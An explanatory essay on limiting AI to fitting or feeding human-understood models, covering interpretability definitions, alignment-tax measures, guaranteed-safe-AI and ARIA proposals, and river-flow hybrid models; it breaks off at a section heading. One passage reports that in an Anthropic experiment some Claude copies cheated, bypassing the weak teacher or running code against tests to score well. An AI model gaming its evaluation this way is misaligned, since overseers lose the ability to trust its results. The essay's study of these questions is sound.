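# Limiting AI to fitting or feeding models that people understand: what capability is lost

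## What the restriction allows and how its cost is measured

Most of today's strongest AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers. A computer adjusts these numbers little by little until the outputs score well on training examples. People write the adjusting procedure but don't choose the numbers, and nobody can state what each number in a finished network means. Such a network is an opaque model. A human-understood model, such as an equation, a simulator or a short list of rules, has parts that people chose and can explain.

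One AI safety proposal would let an AI fit the parameters of models that people understand, or propose inputs to them, but never hand over a trained system that nobody can read. The purpose is to let people check a model before they rely on it. The restriction gives up whatever capability the opaque system would have added, and measuring that loss requires some definitions.

### One line, and how much of it an AI may touch

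Suppose a household wants to predict how much gas it will burn tomorrow. Someone suggests the equation

gas = a + b × cold

where "gas" is cubic metres per day and "cold" is the number of degrees by which the outdoor temperature falls below 18 °C. The form of the equation, meaning the choice of these variables and the decision to join them by a straight line, is its structure. The numbers a and b are its parameters, which a computer sets from last winter's meter readings while the structure stays fixed. Say they come out as 2 and 0.5. The input is tomorrow's cold: ten degrees gives a forecast of 7 cubic metres. Both parameters mean something. The household burns a on cooking and hot water whatever the weather, and b reflects how fast the house leaks heat.

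The restriction plainly permits an AI to fit static parameters, which it sets once for each house. This is the least freedom an AI can have here.

Dynamic parameters are more contentious. A neural network resets a and b every day based on the recent weather, the calendar and other useful inputs, which makes the model a hybrid of equation and network. There are decent reasons to want this, such as people opening their windows in April. But the network can also set b to zero and put its entire forecast into a, which leaves the equation and its labels in place but with no effect on the forecast.

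Something close to this happens in practice. In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) had a network reset the parameters of a simple river model at every time step. When they removed most of the hydrology from the river model, the network could compensate for the missing parts, so good forecasts were not evidence that the equations were sound. When they kept a well-tested structure, though, the network used it consistently, and they could recover internal quantities that the model had not been trained to predict. Dynamic parameters are therefore disputed, and whether they let the network bypass the equations may depend on the model. In *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) propose a diagnostic, based on information entropy, for whether a given hybrid model effectively bypasses its human-written constraints.

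An AI can also propose inputs to the model without changing it. The household might ask for the cheapest renovation that keeps gas use under 4 cubic metres on a cold day. The AI suggests plans, and a human-written program, the checker, calculates what each would achieve. Proof checkers and physics simulators do the same job on a larger scale. The restriction permits this even if the AI is opaque, because whether a plan is accepted depends on the checker's calculation. The weakness is that the checker may leave out something that matters, such as daylight, and so might pass a plan to brick up all the windows.

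A bolder AI could propose the structure itself. In symbolic regression a machine searches for a short formula that fits the data, and might come back with

gas = a + b × cold + c × cold × wind

A person recognises that the last term represents draughts and accepts it. A strict reading of the restriction excludes this formula because people did not write it, but a looser reading allows it because they understood it before they used it. Both readings exclude a formula with forty terms that nobody recognises.

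Beyond that lies the thing the restriction forbids, a trained network that takes in the weather and the date and returns a number.

### The AI that does the work and the product it delivers

A large language model could have suggested the draught formula. People can understand the formula but not the language model, so it matters which of the two the restriction covers.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. With a deep neural network, people understand the learning algorithm but not how the learned one reaches its results. A safety rule could apply to either. If it covers only the learned model, any AI may search for that model, as long as people understand the result. If people must also understand the AI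 that does the searching, they are left with ordinary curve fitting and older search programs. Tegmark takes the first approach in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on keeping control of very capable systems. In his proposal, a neural network learns the task, and people then replace it with formally verified code that captures what it learned.

The proposal as worded above, never to hand over a system nobody can read, limits the product. It sacrifices far less capability than a limit on the search would, since the strongest AI available can still do the searching, but it also protects less. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the company's language model Claude searched for better ways to train a strong model from a weaker model's demonstrations. They shared their findings and code, which people could inspect. Some copies cheated.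 On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it skipped the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer every time. On a task that required predicting whether a piece of code was correct, another ran the code against tests. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but warned that later systems may produce ideas that people find much harder to verify. A limit on the product also does not restrict what an opaque AI does to the computers around it while it works.

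### What counts as understanding

Without a test for "understood", any formula that fits on paper would count. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and distinguished several meanings. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure; for example, one can prove that fitting a straight line always ends at the same answer. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies Lipton's scheme to a range of current methods, and caps the depth of its standard decision trees so that a person can follow them.

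Requiring that a person be able to work through a model's arithmetic is strict, and perhaps the wrong test. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) prefers "what if" questions, and defines a model as intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to an input feature will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. Its example is a model that judges whether a passage of text is positive or negative by adding up weights for thousands of words. Although nobody could do that addition in their head, anyone can look up the weight of "dreadful" and tell what deleting the word would do. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn and colleagues, 2022) adopts a similar criterion from the philosophers of science Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, by which a theory is intelligible to scientists who can recognise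 its characteristic consequences without exact calculation.

Combining Lipton's decomposability with the what-if test gives a workable definition: a person understands a model if they can say what each part stands for and predict what changing that part does. The gas equation meets this definition. If b doubles, perhaps because the loft hatch is left open all winter, the forecast for a ten-degree day rises from 7 to 12. A neural network does not meet it, because nobody can say what a single weight deep inside the network stands for. Following the arithmetic does not help much. Creel observes that someone with the weights of a small network could trace an image through it neuron by neuron and still not know why the network classified it correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. The definition also shows where the problem with dynamic parameters lies, since a person can understand the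 equation in the gas hybrid but not the network that resets b every morning.

A model may be hard to understand even if it is of a type usually considered interpretable. Lipton argues that a linear model with enough variables, or an unwieldy list of rules, could be less transparent than a compact neural network. A large model can also be comprehensible if it is well organised. Alex Flint, in *Search versus design*, calls an artefact comprehensible if a simple and accurate story describes it, and if it consists of parts that are comprehensible in the same way, with only a little glue between them. By this definition a car is comprehensible, but a tree is not, even after centuries of botany. Flint adds that engineers build each part and its story together, whereas a machine search for a high score alone doesn't require a story, and people who try to supply one afterwards have a much harder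 job. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about machine-proposed structures, even short ones.

De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, treat understanding as an ability that comes in degrees and depends on the person's role. A taxi driver, for example, understands the car well enough until it breaks down. They too would test understanding with what-if questions, using different ones for a device's operator and its designer. Whether real users of a given model pass such a test has to be determined by experiment.

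Someone who passes this test understands the model but may not understand the world it describes. In one of Lipton's examples, a linear model predicts flu risk, and its weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy or weak immunity. A reader could predict the model's output perfectly and still get the wrong idea about vaccines.

### Measuring the price

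LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion forum for AI safety, defines a term that safety researchers use for what is given up to make a system safer. The alignment tax is whatever extra is spent or lost, such as developer time, computing or performance, to ensure that a system is aligned (roughly, that it does what people intend), compared with building an unaligned one. It can range from nothing, which leaves no reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all performance.

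In current technical work, the term often means the difference between two scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) takes a language model's score on a general test before safety training and subtracts its score afterwards. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, adds that the comparison should hold the level of safety fixed. Few comparisons between readable and opaque models do this. A hydrologist comparing an equation with a neural network, for example, measures forecast accuracy and has no reason to measure safety. The result shows the capability lost under the restriction but leaves open how much safety the restriction adds.

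*Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) separates how well a system performs, how much it costs, and how soon anyone can build it. Which matters most depends on the contest. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the first sufficiently capable AI improves itself very rapidly and determines the outcome, so a project whose system is twice as capable and half the price loses because it arrives 100 days late. The distinction suggests measuring how much the restriction lowers a system's performance, raises its cost, and delays its completion.

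The performance loss is the opaque model's score minus the restricted model's, divided by the opaque model's gain over the older human-made baseline. In an invented example, the baseline scores 60, the opaque model 90, and the restricted model 84. The opaque model gained 30 points and the restricted model fell 6 short of it, so the restriction lost 6 / 30, or 20%, of the gain. The loss is negative if the restricted model beats the opaque one, and more than 100% if it does worse than the baseline.

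The share lost is one minus the performance gap recovered, a measure used by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained strong language models on the error-prone answers of weak ones and measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a properly trained strong model this closed. When a model of about GPT-2's level supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, plain training typically recovered about half the gap, and a modified training objective nearly 80%.

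The share of the gain that is lost can easily change even when the restricted model stays the same. If someone tunes the old method until it scores 75, the same 6 missing points become 40% of the gain. If instead the opaque model is trained carelessly and reaches only 85, the loss falls to 4%. A small gap between the models also makes the share less reliable. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a test in which the weak model scored 11.4 and the strong one 19.6 on 500 mathematics questions. Each question is worth 0.2 points, so one lucky answer from the model under test shifts the result by more than 2% of the gap. On a set of 5,000 questions, the gap was almost a third wider.

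The effort put into finding a method matters at least as much. In Anthropic's experiment, two researchers spent seven days on the best earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Copies of Claude, after five more days and about $18,000, recovered 97% with the same pair of models, so the search for a better method alone cut the loss from 77% to 3%. Some of that gain was specific to the test, since the winning method recovered only 47% on coding tasks and brought no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on a production model. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues give an example of a fair comparison. They calibrated the plain river model separately for every river basin with two established methods and kept the better result, and they checked that their opaque network came within 0.02 of published scores before comparing the two.

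Lag, measured in years, does not depend on the old baseline. If an opaque model first scored 84 in 2018 and a restricted one reached that score in 2023, the lag is five years. Measuring it requires dated records on a stable test. In a field that has stalled, a trivial difference in score can amount to a lag of a decade. If the restricted method has never caught up, the lag so far is only a lower bound.

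The remaining measure is the extra labour or computing that the restricted method needs to reach the same score. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike converts lost performance into computing. If a safer model must produce two answers and keep the better one to match its rival, it uses twice the computing, which he counts as a tax of 100%. For human-understood models, the larger item is often the time experts spend writing and revising the equations. Some of that work only has to be done once. Discussing the work of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who builds small readable predictors, Flint argues that the real trade-off is between interpretability and ease of implementation, since the search algorithms for such predictors are hard to invent, though anyone can reuse them once they are written. If no readable model can reach the score, extra labour and computing do not close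 the gap, and only the first measure still gives a number.

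## Safety proposals that rely on models people can read

Some AI safety researchers would deliberately accept this loss of capability. The general argument for doing so comes from computer security, where engineers make a program secure by restricting how they build it, because securing an arbitrary program afterwards is much harder. For example, a programmer who allows only loops that count down from a fixed number can easily prove that the program stops, but may never find out whether an arbitrary compiled program does. Even a simple program can be hard to analyze. The Collatz rule halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. A child can follow it, yet mathematicians tried for decades without success to prove that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Training might leave puzzles like this inside a neural network, and people can avoid them by choosing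 the parts themselves.

In *Search versus design*, Flint imagines that lives depend on a program that sorts lists of whole numbers. A neural network trained on unlimited examples could pass every test, but some lists would always be longer than the longest one tested. To trust the network, Flint would take it apart, describe in rough code what each piece did, and check whether the pieces together sort correctly. A programmer who writes the sorting program directly has a readable version from the start. Aviation regulators also require more than tests before they approve a new aircraft. The manufacturer has to describe how each subsystem works.

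Sorting is a favourable example because people already know how to do it. Flint concedes that nobody knew how to hand-write a program that tells cats from dogs, though training produces one easily. Unlike hand design, training also improves with more computing power, so Flint proposes automating design until it scales the same way.

Nora Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that AI agents can now produce more code in an hour than a team of programmers once produced in months, but people's ability to check it has not kept pace. Flint's account of design suggests why. Designers alternate between construction, which adds pieces, and factorization, which rearranges them until each has a short and accurate description. Agents that speed up only construction will leave people with plain code that they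 still can't follow.

### How much of the system people must be able to read

Constructability, the most literal of the proposals, has language models write the AI system as plain code, so people have to understand code instead of a trained network. Shintani's AI to Learn rules let a person use opaque AI during the work but allow no opaque part in the deliverable. Shintani has tried the rules on Kepler's law of planetary motion. Both proposals are limited to what plain code can do. If neither people nor language models can write a readable program for a task like telling cats from dogs, the product has to do without that ability, and the opaque model's entire gain over older methods is lost.

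In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose letting the AI that does the work stay opaque and surrounding it with parts people can read. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, ideally a proof but possibly a bound on the probability of failure. For the household that wants a cheap renovation, the AI proposes the plans, the world model describes the physics of the building, and the specification might require that the house use under 4 cubic metres of gas on a cold day and that every room keep its windows.

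The amount of modelling this takes varies widely between tasks. In one of their examples, a language model translates old software from the programming language C into Rust, and the verifier has to prove that the two programs behave alike and that the new one lacks certain security holes. The world model only needs to cover the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. A medical diagnosis agent, another of their examples, needs a world model of the human body and of everything outside it that contributes to disease.

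Specifications vary just as much in how hard they are to write. A self-driving car can have a rulebook, but "never give harmful advice" requires a definition of harm and a model detailed enough to trace the advice's consequences. Substitutes that are easier to measure tend to fail when a capable system optimizes for them.

People need to understand the world model, the specification and the program that checks proofs, which can be a few hundred lines long, but not the AI or even the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to be easier in some fields than making the AI itself readable. The rules of chess, for instance, are much simpler than a strategy for playing chess well.

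How far people can read the world model depends on how it came about. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI's design. |
| 1 | A trained, opaque simulator. |
| 2 | A trained system that generates causal models. People test whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have written. |
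| 3 | One or more causal models, possibly drafted with machine learning, that human experts have fully audited. |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics. |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. |

The restriction to human-understood models falls between levels 2 and 3. At level 1, people rely on one opaque system to check another. At level 2, people can read any single causal model that the system generates, but not the part that sets each model's weight. A project can also mix levels, using strict models of its sensors and looser models of the people it deals with.

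Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI began at level 2. In the early version that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, a neural network learns to produce theories in proportion to their probability given the data. Training can favour theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back without losing their meaning, so that people can inspect them.

The current version is a Predictor that estimates how probable statements are. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a team led by Bengio trains it on statements that carry their epistemic context (roughly, who asserted them and on what basis). The team argues that the Predictor can honestly predict what agents will do without being an agent that selects its outputs to reach a goal. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit that develops the system, starts from the principle that understanding of any depth can be separated from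 preferences about how the world turns out. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the Predictor as a supervisor for other systems. For example, it can forecast the likely consequences of a software patch before an AI agent installs it.

This argument depends on how the Predictor learns, so people have to understand the training method but not the finished network. The restriction would rule out an opaque Predictor no matter how honest it was. Bengio's team doesn't expect safety to reduce accuracy, because in their framework the constraints that make the predictions accurate also penalize coordinated deception. They add that their guarantees don't stop anyone from building the Predictor into an agent. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing for training and evaluating the core components at scale, so a measured comparison with ordinary models is probably still to come.

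In *Research Agenda*, Thane Ruthenis proposes building a "standalone world-model", a body of knowledge with no agent attached, that people could read in full. It should contain enough for people to work out, for example, how to interpret neural networks or enhance human intelligence. A machine would produce it by compressing a huge and varied collection of data into the shortest description it can find in a language that people know, such as Python. To shorten the description, the machine has to find regularities in the data. Including a neural network lengthens the description, because every weight has to be written out, so the machine should use simpler definitions where they exist. Ruthenis compares reading the result to learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook together.

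Ruthenis guesses that the research would take a small group three to five years, and considers less than a decade realistic. Ruthenis regards the theory of learning an abstraction from suitable samples as well developed, but had only preliminary ideas about how a machine would find those samples in raw data. Ruthenis also expects readability to add only a fixed computing overhead, since any general programming language can interpret any other with an interpreter of fixed length. But this argument limits only the length of the description, not how long a machine needs to find it or how long people need to read it.

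### What the safeguards cost, and an attempt to find out

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that guaranteed safe AI systems could stay competitive with systems that have no guarantees. They expect developers to reuse much of the work, including a good specification and a general verification method, across many systems. Thorough safety tests, by contrast, have to be repeated for each new AI, which tempts developers to test less thoroughly. Formal proofs currently require a great deal of specialised labour, even for simple properties of software. They propose having AI do this work, using a system that trains only on mathematics and computer science and acts only on a theorem prover.

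These arguments are mostly about labour. The guarantee can also reduce performance, because a verifier has to reject a good action if nobody can prove it safe. Making proofs easier to find reduces this loss when a proof exists, but not when the world model is too vague to support one.

ARIA's £59 million programme aimed partly to find out how competitive systems that rely on models people can read could be. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), written by the programme's first director, sets out a plan for a "gatekeeper" that would keep an autonomous AI within agreed limits. Frontier models would help experts write a mathematical model of, for example, an electricity grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. Teams of people would audit both. Other copies of the frontier models would search for proofs, and a further copy would become a controller that is easy to verify. When verification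 failed, a backup controller with stronger guarantees but worse performance would take over.

ARIA divided the work into tools, machine learning and applications. The machine-learning part was a direct response to doubts that provably safe AI could compete economically. It aimed to produce, at least in simulation, a controller with proven bounds that beat uncertified controllers on both performance and resilience. The applications part aimed to get a real organisation to use such a controller. Dalrymple suggested that achieving even a little over 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value with safeguarded systems, and finishing the whole task in under 15 years, might persuade rival powers to cooperate.

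The machine-learning part never reached its main phase. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded expectations. He said that many of the capabilities ARIA had meant to fund now seemed likely to arrive without its funding, and that the selection process would more likely than not have ended with no successful team. ARIA therefore stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed and moved the £18 million to the tools.

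ARIA then dropped its planned call for applications in physical systems such as power grids. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the aim had been to show a much less risky way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service, but developers had made high-risk AI openly available, which the plan had assumed they might not do. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who stayed on as technical adviser. In the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before and turns to cybersecurity first. The programme is due to end in 2027, and ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists rolling funding for cybersecurity as open.

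ARIA changed course because unrestricted AI improved too fast, not because verified controllers had performed badly, but it cancelled the experiment that would have measured how much capability these controllers lose. Kokotajlo warned about this kind of delay in his comparison, since a safer system matters less if its rival arrives first.

The new focus has a better record. In an earlier American defence programme, HACMS, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Ammann acknowledges that proving such software correct has taken steeply more effort as the software gets larger, but is betting that AI can change this.

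### Whether anyone can write the world model

Software is easy to model because people made it. The main objection to these proposals is that readable models of much else, if they must be good enough to be useful, may be unworkable even with a vast amount of AI labour, because the world contains too many facts and most of them have exceptions. Suppose AI systems write a model with a million statements, and an expert can audit 100 a day. A hundred experts would finish in 100 working days, which a government could afford. But statements interact, and a million of them form about 500 billion pairs, so people could understand each statement without anyone understanding what the whole model implies.

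Ruthenis replies that people already manage this. They understand a body through its organs and tissues, and an economy through its main actors, so each step fits into working memory. If the world has this layered structure, its shortest description should be layered too, and nobody needs to check most of the 500 billion pairs. A reader who meets an unfamiliar term could trace its definition back to something in plain Python and work forward again.

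Earlier attempts to have machines learn in symbols failed, which Ruthenis attributes to the difficulty of searching through symbolic structures step by step. The new plan avoids this difficulty by requiring only that the result be symbolic, however it is found. But the human mind is weaker evidence for the plan than it seems, because people can recognise a cat without being able to write down how they do it. Ruthenis grants that parts of human knowledge may be accessible only to intuition, but expects that a machine-made model as understandable as people's own would be good enough.

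Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people may be unable to write accurate models of human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems entirely by hand. They say language models could draft these as probabilistic programs, but expect predictive accuracy to be one of the main difficulties. In the plan for ARIA, Dalrymple cites the computer scientist Richard Sutton's warning that the world is endlessly complex and that people should not try to build that complexity into their systems. ARIA's tools were therefore to provide a language for writing models, and AI assistants would write the models in it under expert supervision.

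If the model is still imperfect, Dalrymple and colleagues would include the uncertainty in the guarantee. Say that a proof covers n steps and that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the guarantee falls to about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. It is valid but soon becomes too weak to be useful, unless the AI acts for short periods and people verify it again before it continues. The paper suggests such time limits.

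They also argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, which would be possible only in a world that someone can model accurately. An accurate model does seem necessary, but the argument doesn't show that it would be readable. It might exist only as the weights of the dangerous AI. They themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate, and point out that such a model would amount to a general AI.

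Some safety proposals deal with people and other very complex systems without trying to predict them. A readable model can list everything a pedestrian might do, without probabilities, and the verifier can require a self-driving car to be safe in every case. This keeps the model readable but makes the car less capable, because it will have to drive very slowly through a town to allow for everything a pedestrian could do.

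Finally, proponents reply that the objection applies to every safety method, because all of them rest on assumptions about the world and a world model only makes those assumptions explicit. If no model is accurate enough to show that a system meets a specification, then presumably nothing else can show it either. This is a fair defence against rival safety methods, but it is less help against a competitor who doesn't want a guarantee and deploys the opaque system.

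ARIA's choices suggest where its directors thought the objection was weakest. Dalrymple wanted the first applications to be in fields that scientists could already understand and predict in principle, and that had an existing method to compare against. Even there, the modelling took a lot of human work. One funded team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to build its library and mathematical models of how the chains operate. For climate, epidemics and the wider economy, where the causes are uncertain and the evidence is mixed, Ammann says it may be necessary to verify that a model is consistent rather than correct.

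## River flow: a network that sets the parameters of a water-balance model

Hydrologists use the weather over a river's basin, the land that drains into it, to forecast how much water the river will carry. For decades they have done this with a few equations that track water through snow, soil and rock. From about 2018, neural networks trained on hundreds of basins at once began to make much more accurate forecasts than these equations. Several groups then tried to match that accuracy by having a network set the equations' parameters. This is close to what the restriction permits. Hydrologists share data and score forecasts the same way, so the loss of accuracy is fairly easy to measure.

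### A basin as a set of buckets

HBV, a Swedish model from the 1970s, treats a basin as a handful of buckets and tracks the water in each as a depth in millimetres, as if spread evenly over the whole basin. The version in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) has buckets for snow, meltwater held in the snow, soil water, upper groundwater and lower groundwater.

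Snow melts by a set number of millimetres for each degree above a threshold. Rain and meltwater reach the soil, which passes on a share that depends on how wet it already is:

passed on = (rain + melt) × (S / F)^β

Here S is the water in the soil, F is the most the soil can hold, and β is a parameter that controls how the share of rain moving on towards the river changes as the soil fills. Suppose the soil can hold 200 mm and now holds 100 mm, β is 2, and 20 mm of rain falls. The share is (100/200)², or a quarter, so 5 mm moves on towards the river and 15 mm stays in the soil. Evaporation then removes water from the soil, more slowly as the soil dries.

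The water that moves on enters the upper groundwater bucket, U, which leaks into the lower one, L. Both drain to the river:

flow = K0 × (U − u) + K1 × U + K2 × L

The K0 term applies only when U is above the threshold u, and produces the fast flow during storms. K2 is usually small, so the lower bucket keeps the river running through dry weeks. A last step delays the flow by the time water takes to travel down the channels.

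HBV is a model that people understand, because it has roughly a dozen parameters and a hydrologist can say what each one stands for and what changing it does. If β fell from 2 to 1 in the example, the soil would pass on 10 mm instead of 5.

The opaque alternative is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM processes weather data one day at a time and updates a list of internal numbers, 64 or 256 of them in the studies below. Learned "gates" determine how much of each number to keep, how much new input to add and how much to pass on to the forecast. Each number works a little like a bucket, but it has no assigned physical meaning, and nothing makes the network conserve water. Hydrologists train one LSTM on hundreds of basins and supply fixed attributes such as area, soil type and forest cover so that it can tell them apart.

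They usually score both kinds of model by the Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency, or NSE:

NSE = 1 − Σ(observed − forecast)² / Σ(observed − average)²

A perfect forecast has an NSE of 1, and one that always gives the river's long-term average has an NSE of 0. If the flows on four days are 1, 2, 6 and 3, their average is 3 and their squared distances from it add up to 14. Forecasts of 1, 3, 5 and 3 have squared errors that add up to 2, so the NSE is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. A forecast that is exactly right on three days but gives 3 on the day of the peak scores only 0.36. Because the errors are squared, NSE depends heavily on high flows. Studies calculate it for each basin and report the median.

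### Training a network through the equations

Hydrologists traditionally calibrate a bucket model one basin at a time, with a search program that tries many sets of parameters. Feng and colleagues instead used differentiable parameter learning, a method from their earlier work. A neural network takes in a basin's attributes and returns its parameters. The HBV equations run on those parameters through years of weather and produce a flow for each day. The computer compares this with the flow recorded at the gauge and works backwards, by the chain rule of calculus, to find how each weight in the network affected the error:

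effect of weight on error = (effect of flow on error) × (effect of parameter on flow) × (effect of weight on parameter)

Suppose the upper bucket holds 50 mm and K1 is 0.1, so it releases 5 mm on a day when it should have released 6. This flow is K1 × 50, so each 0.01 added to K1 adds 0.5 mm, and the network's weights should shift so that K1 rises towards 0.12. Nobody has to know the correct K1 for any basin. The same network sets K1 for all the basins, so the shift also changes K1 in others with similar soils and slopes.

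The equations have to allow this backward calculation, so they must be written in software that tracks derivatives. The hydrology can otherwise stay the same.

On 671 US basins, ordinary HBV with parameters from such a network reached a median NSE of 0.628. A modified version reached 0.694 with static parameters, and 0.715 when an LSTM reset two of them every day (β and an exponent that controls evaporation). An LSTM that forecast the flow directly reached 0.72. The modified model missed 28% of the direct LSTM's gain over ordinary HBV when its parameters were static, and 5% when two of them changed daily.

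In 2022 this restriction seemed to sacrifice almost no capability. But Xia (2026) points out in *From hydrological laws to catchment models* that the modified model was sixteen copies of HBV run in parallel, each with its own parameters, and that the forecast was their average. A basin may contain rocky slopes that shed rain within hours and flat fields that hold it for weeks. Sixteen soil buckets can respond at sixteen different speeds, while a model with only one has to use a compromise between the slopes and the fields.

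Most of the improvement came from averaging multiple copies of HBV. Xia cites a 2026 test by Poudel and Steinschneider in which sixteen copies with static parameters scored 0.71 and a single copy scored 0.63. Daily parameters added only 0.018 to the sixteen-copy model. A hydrologist can interpret any one copy, but the copies weren't assigned to particular hillsides, and each basin now has around 200 parameters. The average therefore fits the definition of a human-understood model less well than HBV does, even though it uses only HBV's equations.

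### Prediction hidden in the parameters

Feng and colleagues warned against making too many parameters dynamic, because the system might turn into a variant of the LSTM and lose its physical meaning. In a test on 669 British basins, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues had an LSTM set all eight parameters of a bucket model every day, within ranges that hydrologists consider plausible. The bucket model, SHM, is a slightly altered HBV. The hybrid reached a median NSE of 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the LSTM alone and 0.76 for SHM with static parameters. The hybrid therefore lost 0.03, or 27%, of the LSTM's 0.11 gain over static SHM.

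They then deliberately damaged the water model. In one version they replaced all of SHM with a single bucket that drains in proportion to how much water it holds. In another, which they named NonSense, they removed the bucket for fast flow and reversed the order of the others, so rain first enters deep groundwater, the slowest store, then a faster underground store, and then the soil.

| Water model | Median NSE, static parameters | Median NSE, parameters reset daily by a network |
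|---|---|---|
| SHM | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| NonSense | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| None (LSTM alone) | – | 0.87 |

When a network set its parameters, the absurd model beat properly calibrated SHM in 60% of the basins. The single bucket, which contains almost no hydrology, did better than the sensible hybrid and lost only 9% of the gain. It scored highest of these hybrids, so choosing by score would have selected the one with the least to understand.

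The single bucket also makes it easy to see how this happens. Its outflow is

flow = S / k

where S is the water in the bucket and k is a drainage time that the network could set anywhere from 1 to 500 days. If the bucket holds 100 mm, the network can produce any flow from 0.2 to 100 mm by its choice of k. For a flow of 4 mm, k has to be 25; for 10 mm the next day, k has to be about 10. The network receives the same weather as the bucket, so it can learn roughly how full the bucket is and return the k that gives the right flow. The label on k still reads "drainage time", but its value is a forecast in disguise. The bucket's only real contribution is to prevent the river from releasing water that never fell.

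In NonSense, training compensated for the reversed order by pushing the drainage times of the first two stores down to the lowest values allowed, so rain passed through them almost at once. The researchers suspect that wider parameter ranges might have raised the score further.

When the water model in a hybrid has a sensible structure, the network has less to compensate for, but the amount varies by basin. In one Scottish basin, the parameters of the SHM hybrid mostly followed the seasons. The soil passed on less water in dry periods and more in wet ones, as a hydrologist would expect. In another, several parameters jumped from day to day, and the NSE rose from 0.73 with static parameters to 0.90, an improvement four times as large as in the seasonal basin. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues argue that a perfect water model would need no changes to its parameters, and that the rapid jumps come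 from the LSTM compensating for what SHM leaves out.

This suggests that the restriction could easily allow people to use dynamic parameters as a diagnosis, which they act on and then discard. Feng and colleagues found that β was highest in October and lowest in March or April, so soil of a given wetness passed on more water in spring. They suggested that deep groundwater, which builds up over the winter, makes a basin respond more strongly to rain, an effect that HBV lacks. They also thought the daily evaporation parameter was standing in for seasonal changes in how much water plants take up. Someone could write down both of these missing processes.

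### Soil moisture as a test of the hybrid

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested whether the hybrid still used its equations as intended by comparing the water in its soil bucket with soil moisture from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions. The median correlation was 0.86. The water in the bucket also rose and fell much as it did in SHM with static parameters, with a correlation of 0.96. So the bucket still seems to represent soil moisture in the hybrid.

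On the comparison with ERA5-Land, the hybrid and SHM with static parameters both scored 0.86, the absurd model 0.85, and the single bucket 0.82. Soil moisture depends so strongly on recent rain and evaporation, which all the models receive as inputs, that almost any bucket will track it. The test would have shown if the hybrid used its soil bucket for something quite different, but it can't distinguish a realistic model structure from an absurd one.

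Another group had already trained a small model, called a probe, to translate a plain LSTM's internal numbers into soil moisture, and reached a correlation of 0.90. Unlike the hybrid, the probe needs some soil-moisture data to train on. Still, access to hidden quantities was the main advantage Acuña Espinoza and colleagues could find for the hybrid over the LSTM, and they concluded that their evidence didn't show a considerable benefit from adding buckets.

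Conserving water also made the hybrid's forecasts worse in some basins. Its NSE fell below zero in 44 basins, compared with 3 for the LSTM. Most of the 44 were also among the worst basins for SHM alone, which suggests faulty inputs. If the rain data for a basin are consistently too low, an LSTM can learn to forecast more water than the data contain, but a bucket model cannot. On 60 basins that had little human influence and were large enough for daily data to capture their floods, the hybrid scored 0.87 and the LSTM 0.88, a loss equal to only 8% of the gain.

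### Three laws and a search run by AI agents

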